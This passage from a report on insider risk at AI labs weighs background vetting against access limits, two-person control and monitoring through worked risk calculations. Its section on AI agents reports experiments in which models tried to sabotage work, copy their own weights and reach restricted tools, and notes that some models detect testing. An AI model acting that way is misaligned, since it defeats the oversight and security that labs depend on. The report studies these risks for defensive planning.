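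Published research gives little help in choosing a detection rate for monitoring, because much of it uses simulated data. Companies rarely share real logs, which are full of private information, and they seldom know which of their employees are undetected insiders. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how artificial logs were generated for researchers. The resulting CERT datasets have become a standard test. In one popular version, 70 of 1,000 simulated employees (7%) are malicious, which is far above any realistic base rate. The simulated insiders also follow scenarios that the designers wrote, so a high score shows that a detector can find those scenarios, but not that it can find a real insider, who may act differently.

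A 95% detection rate borrowed from such a study deserves as much skepticism as an assumption that vetting catches 80% of future spies. But a lab can test its monitoring directly. Its security team can have a few authorized employees try to move dummy files, without warning the analysts, and count how many attempts lead to a suspension in time. The lab can't test vetting this way, because fabricated job applications can't show who will turn in five years. A lab that runs realistic tests can therefore defend a precise figure for monitoring more easily than one for vetting, at least for the kinds of theft it has tried.

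### Privacy law and staff who raise safety concerns

US federal law generally allows employers to monitor their own systems, especially with employees' consent, but some states add conditions. California requires larger companies to tell employees what personal information they collect and why. It also prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting fingerprints or face scans, which affects any lab that wants to match faces at login. European data protection law goes further, requiring labs with staff in Europe to justify monitoring as necessary and proportionate. None of these rules prevents a lab from logging operations on the weights, but they restrict reading messages or tracking people outside work much more.

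Broad monitoring can also make employees afraid to raise safety concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The Act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A lab that logs every page its staff open could work out who used the channel, so it needs to keep that channel outside its ordinary monitoring.

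A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate security from disagreement about safety. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

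The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about sensitive information and still enforce it in a way that frightens people who did nothing wrong. The dispute is about information sharing rather than monitoring software, but it shows what employees may fear if security staff read their messages. Employees who worry that talking to an evaluator could end their careers may stop doing it, and may also stop telling the security team about a colleague's odd behavior.

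Extra monitoring can make a lab catch fewer insiders overall if it discourages colleagues from reporting. Suppose colleagues would report half of all insiders in time and software would catch 20% of the rest, so that the lab stops 60% in total. If the lab then starts reading private messages, the software catches 30% of the insiders whom nobody reports, but warier colleagues report only 35%, and the total falls to 54.5%. These figures are invented, but INSA warns that intrusive monitoring can damage morale and trust, and the Secret Service study suggests that coworkers often know something first.

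A lab can avoid much of this harm by watching its systems more closely than its employees' opinions. It can log every operation on the weights, leave most conversations unmonitored, and tell staff in writing which contacts with evaluators and regulators it permits. If an alert involves someone who has recently raised a safety concern, a person outside that employee's management chain should review the evidence before the lab goes beyond a temporary suspension. The lab should apply the same suspension rule to everyone. Otherwise a malicious insider could file a complaint to delay being suspended, and an honest critic could reasonably see any suspension as punishment.

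## Assigning the credit: a worked calculation and a review of the plan

A planner can multiply the estimates for vetting, access minimization, two-person control and monitoring to calculate how much insider risk remains and how much of the reduction came from each measure. The numbers below are illustrative, and a lab should replace them with its own.

### The base calculation

Suppose all 1,000 people at a lab can copy the weights, and 0.05% of them would steal the weights in a given year if nothing stopped them. The lab should then expect 0.5 thefts a year, or one every two years. Each security measure leaves some fraction of that risk in place.

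| Measure | Risk it leaves | Expected thefts a year | Credit | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.5 | | Assumed base rate |
| Vetting | 75% | 0.375 | 4% | Upper half of the estimated range for background investigations |
| Access cut from 1,000 people to 20 | 2% | 0.0075 | 54% | Headcount |
| Two-person control | 10% | 0.00075 | 32% | About one lone insider in ten finds a partner |
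| Monitoring | 50% | 0.000375 | 10% | Assumed; the lab would have to test it |

The final figure is one theft in about 2,700 years. It should not be treated as a forecast, because it assumes that the four measures fail independently.

Some of the inputs are also generous. A 25% reduction from vetting is well above the 11% to 16% that the working detection rate implies. The figure for two-person control matches a database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, in which about 10% of cases were conspiracies, but other data on collusion suggest 12% to 24%. Planners may also tend to underestimate collusion. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most called a single insider a highly credible threat, and none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

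Chemical plants have long used this kind of calculation. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA* describes layer of protection analysis, in which engineers estimate how often something will go wrong and how likely each safeguard is to fail, then compare the result with the risk the company is willing to tolerate. They work in orders of magnitude, which is about as much precision as an insider-risk calculation can support.

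### How to divide the credit

If we subtract the thefts that each measure prevents, one measure at a time, the credit each measure gets depends on the order. For the same lab and staff, vetting prevents 0.125 thefts a year (25% of the total reduction) if it is counted first, but 0.000125 (0.03%) if it is counted last.

A logarithmic scale avoids this problem by basing each measure's credit on the factor by which it divides the risk. The four measures together divide the risk by 1,333, which has a natural logarithm of 7.20. Vetting divides it by 1.33, which has a logarithm of 0.29. Vetting's credit is therefore 0.29/7.20, or 4%, wherever it comes in the order. If vetting removed 75% of the risk, far more than the evidence supports, its credit would be about 17%.

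A reasonable alternative to the logarithmic scale is to average vetting's contribution over all 24 possible orders, which gives about 8%. A plan should therefore specify its method, and a reviewer should apply the same method to every plan.

Changing the other inputs has less effect on vetting's credit than one might expect.

| Change to the base calculation | Expected thefts a year | Vetting's credit |
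|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000375 | 4% |
| Vetting removes 75% | 0.000125 | 17% |
| Recruiters target custodians, who are five times as likely to turn | 0.0019 | 5% |
| Approvers examine only one request in three | 0.0025 | 5% |
| Same careless approvers, but 300 people have access and monitoring stops only 10% | 0.0675 | 14% |

In the last row, vetting gets more than three times as much credit as in the base calculation because the rest of the plan is worse, although vetting is no better at finding insiders. A high credit for vetting may therefore indicate weak controls elsewhere.

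### Why a small share can still be worth paying for

Vetting can be good value despite its 4% share. Because the factors multiply, it removes 25% of whatever risk the other measures leave. Without it, the base lab would expect 0.0005 thefts a year instead of 0.000375. The lab could get the same improvement by cutting its 20 custodians to 15, but if it needs all 20 to keep its systems running, vetting may be the cheapest option.

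Suppose the theft of the weights would cost $10 billion. Vetting then saves the base lab an average of $1.25 million a year. Checks on its 20 custodians, at $50,000 each, cost $1 million, so they roughly pay for themselves even if the lab repeats them every year. At the lab in the last row of the table, vetting saves $225 million a year, and checks on all 300 people cost $15 million. Vetting is well worth its cost there, but cutting the access list to 20 would save more, about $630 million a year.

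These savings depend on vetting stopping people whom the other measures would miss. Suppose half of would-be thieves are clumsy and half are skilled. Vetting stops half of the clumsy ones and none of the skilled ones, or 25% overall. Monitoring stops 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones, or 50% overall. Monitoring alone therefore leaves 50% of the risk. Adding vetting lowers that to 47.5%, which is a 5% cut in the remaining risk rather than 25%, because monitoring would have caught most of the clumsy thieves anyway.

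### Planted, recruited and disaffected insiders

Vetting reduces risk more when it stops the insiders who are best at getting past the other controls. The next table shows when this happens by repeating the calculation as if all the risk came from one type of insider.

| | Planted | Recruited | Disaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk left by vetting | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Risk left by cutting access to 20 people | 10% | 10% | 2% |
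| Risk left by two-person control | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Risk left by monitoring | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Expected thefts a year | 0.005 | 0.0079 | 0.00036 |
| Vetting's credit | 15% | 3% | 1% |

A planted insider already has a hidden tie on the day of the check, so vetting is most effective here, stopping an assumed 50% of planted insiders. The other measures are less effective than in the base calculation because a sponsor can direct its candidate toward a custodian's job, help find a partner and teach the candidate to avoid attention. But the 50% figure assumes a thorough investigation with access to government files. If the sponsor's tie isn't in those files and vetting stops only 10% of planted insiders, its credit drops from 15% to 3%.

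The same controls are weakened against recruited insiders, because a foreign service can also choose whom to approach. But most recruited insiders have nothing to hide when they are hired. Coerced insiders are similar, except that a kidnapper can threaten both approvers at once, as the Northern Bank robbers did.

Most of the evidence about disaffected insiders appears after they are hired. The table gives monitoring a better figure for this group on the assumption that the lab would act when coworkers notice worrying behavior. The employers in a sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite failed to do this.

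A real lab faces a mix of all three. If 20% of its insiders were planted, 40% recruited and 40% disaffected, vetting would stop only 18% of them, but it would lower the remaining risk by 24%, from 0.0057 thefts a year to 0.0043. This is because vetting works best on planted insiders, whom the other controls handle badly. This is the best argument for investing in vetting against states, but it depends almost entirely on the 50% figure for planted insiders, which no one has measured.

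### When vetting deserves more credit

Some people at a lab may be able to get around the other safeguards. Suppose five administrators can each turn off the second approval and edit the monitoring records, so that only vetting and the small size of the group protect against them. Before vetting, they add 0.0025 expected thefts a year, five times as many as all 20 custodians combined. A check on one administrator therefore prevents 20 times as much risk as the same check on a custodian.

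Guards are a similar case in the physical world. According to Bunn and Sagan, guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database. Until changes to a lab's approval system require two people, the system's administrators should get the deepest investigations, even if their job titles sound less sensitive than researchers'.

Vetting also matters more at a small lab where three custodians each have to be able to act alone. The lab can't shorten the list much further, and it has no second approver. Vetting supplies 29% of the reduction that doesn't come from the short list at this lab, compared with 9% at the base lab. With only three people to investigate, the lab can also be very thorough.

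Safeguards that fail together are another reason to give vetting more credit. AIChE lists independence among the core attributes of a protection layer, but *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) points out that many layers are only "almost" independent, because they share something like electricity or cooling water. At an AI lab, the approvals and the monitoring might share a login system. If everyone who defeats the second approval also defeats the monitoring, the base lab's risk doubles to 0.00075. A background investigation doesn't depend on that login system, so it still works when the system fails.

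Insiders can also act when a safeguard is weakest. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass two radiation monitors on the way to a vault. On Thursdays a neighboring building released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive monitor, so staff switched it off. The monitor worked on most days, but an insider planning a theft could wait for Thursday. A control's average success rate can therefore greatly overstate how well it works against people who know its schedule.

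However, vetting can itself be the shared weakness if one favorable decision makes a person a custodian, an approver and an escort for visitors.

### Research knowledge

Fewer controls protect a lab's research methods than protect its weights. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 employees understand an important unpublished training method. Any of them can describe it to a friend without a second person's approval, and monitoring stops perhaps 10% of leaks. If vetting removes 25% of the risk, the lab should expect about one leak every ten years, and vetting gets 18% of the credit. If vetting removed 75% of the risk, it would get 51% of the credit, more than all the other measures combined.

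*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for clearance-style vetting partly on the grounds that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. It adds that companies without the right vetting can't bid on classified contracts, but eligibility for those contracts belongs in a separate part of the plan.

The knowledge a lab most wants to protect may be the easiest to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism behind modern language models, for example, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

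They also identify two routes that their framework for model weights did not include, and vetting does little about either. One is elicitation, in which someone draws out technical details through friendly conversation with a researcher who doesn't realize what is happening. Even a loyal researcher with a clean background can reveal details this way, for example at a conference. The other is former employees. If 15% of the 300 leave each year and the lab replaces them, after three years 135 people outside the company know the method or its successors, and the lab no longer rechecks any of them.

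Dividing the research into compartments shifts some of the credit back to access minimization. If each of the 300 people knows only one-sixth of the secrets, the lab may have just as many leaks, but each one reveals a sixth as much. When credit is measured by the amount of research lost, vetting's share falls from 18% to about 8%. Compartments also hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. Access lists for weights mostly avoid this problem.

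The value of research knowledge also falls faster than the cost of protecting it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A method that rivals will discover for themselves by next spring may not justify a six-month investigation of everyone who knows it.

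### AI agents with access

AI agents that can reach a lab's sensitive systems are insiders, but background checks don't cover them because they have no employment or personal history to investigate. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most US government definitions of an insider refer to a person or to personnel, so existing insider-threat programs may leave out AI models. In experiments, models have tried to sabotage work, copy their own weights and gain access to restricted tools. The paper cautions that behavior in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary use.

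Labs already give agents this access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab whose internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and could technically try to change it. An agent can also cause a leak without any harmful aim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show an employee material from a project they aren't allowed to see.

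Suppose agents add 0.001 expected thefts a year to the base lab after all the technical controls. Vetting the staff then lowers the total from 0.0015 to 0.001375, a reduction of 8% instead of 25%. As agents take over more of the work, vetting covers a smaller share of the insider risk, even if it remains just as effective for staff.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. This is a good reason to include agents in a plan, but agents differ from people in an important way. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy would misuse its access in some situation, the others probably would too. A thousand such agents are closer to one insider with a thousand accounts than to a thousand separate employees. A lab therefore shouldn't count approval by a second copy of the same model as two-person control.

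For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to vetting is testing it before giving it access. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, followed by continuous monitoring and controls that hold even if both fail. A lab can put a model through the same tempting situation thousands of times, which it can't do with a job applicant. But some models can tell when they are being tested, so a good result doesn't prove that a model will behave well later. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat, although the first version of their standard has no measures designed specifically for that threat. It does require experiments run by models to take place in restricted environments outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

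A plan should give agents their own line in the calculation, with vetting set to zero.

### A procedure for reviewers

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report to regulators on the means, motive and opportunity of possible insiders. Vetting is evidence about motive, while access limits and monitoring are evidence about opportunity. The details would go in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could exploit them. A reviewer with access to the annex can work through these steps.

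1. **Count the people and agents with access.** The plan should give separate numbers for those who can query a model, fine-tune it and reach its weights, including contractors and the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. It should list administrators who can bypass a control, since their risk needs a separate calculation.

2. **Require a number and a source for each measure.** Chemical companies have struggled with this even after years of practice. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined companies' calculations for fuel tanks. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *The "original" LOPA*, one concern was whether the data behind the companies' numbers were representative. A lab should give a range for each number, say whether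 it comes from a test, published research or a guess, and present the strongest argument against its own conclusion.

A supplier's confidence in its product is not evidence that the product works. Bunn and Sagan describe a company so sure of its radiation monitor that it gave a security expert a sample to test it with. The expert carried the sample through undetected three times out of five. A low number of flagged employees isn't good evidence either, because a lab that hardly looks for problems will also flag few people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* nevertheless treats a low number as a favorable sign.

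3. **Count each benefit once.** A new arrest that turns up in a database search belongs to vetting, and an alert from a server log belongs to monitoring. If the lab rejects ten candidates and leaves their jobs empty, the benefit of having fewer people belongs to access minimization. The lab shouldn't add a separate figure for deterrence unless it can show that vetting kept away people whom the investigation would have missed.

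4. **Look for shared failures.** For every pair of measures, the reviewer should ask whether one person, account or piece of software could defeat both. If so, the plan should count only the stronger of the two until the lab separates them.

5. **Remove vetting entirely.** Suppose the lab will accept one theft in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. The base plan passes without vetting, at 0.0005. Another lab has 100 custodians and claims that vetting removes 75% of the risk, with the other measures unchanged. Its plan passes at 0.000625, but without vetting the figure is 0.0025 and the plan fails. That lab could pass without relying on vetting by cutting its list to 40 people. If it can't, it should either show strong evidence for the 75% or admit that it hasn't met its target.

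Failing this test isn't a reason to stop vetting. Almost any plan will fail it for research knowledge, because so few other controls apply. The lab then has to decide whether to accept the higher risk or share the knowledge with fewer people.

6. **Reject any plan that relaxes other controls for cleared staff.** If the base lab let cleared custodians act alone, its risk would rise tenfold. Vetting would have to stop 92.5% of future insiders to make up for the missing second approval, while the evidence supports a detection rate of 10% to 40%. Thiergart and colleagues do the opposite in their standard, where the most thoroughly vetted staff are also the most closely monitored and still work in pairs.

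The lab may object that extra safeguards can backfire. Sagan has argued that they can introduce new ways to fail, tempt people to leave the work to others and encourage managers to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security force and found support for two of these three effects. But Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards and don't show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. A lab may drop a control that its own tests show to be useless or harmful, but it should then drop it for everyone. A clearance can be a condition of access, but not a reason to remove the second approver.
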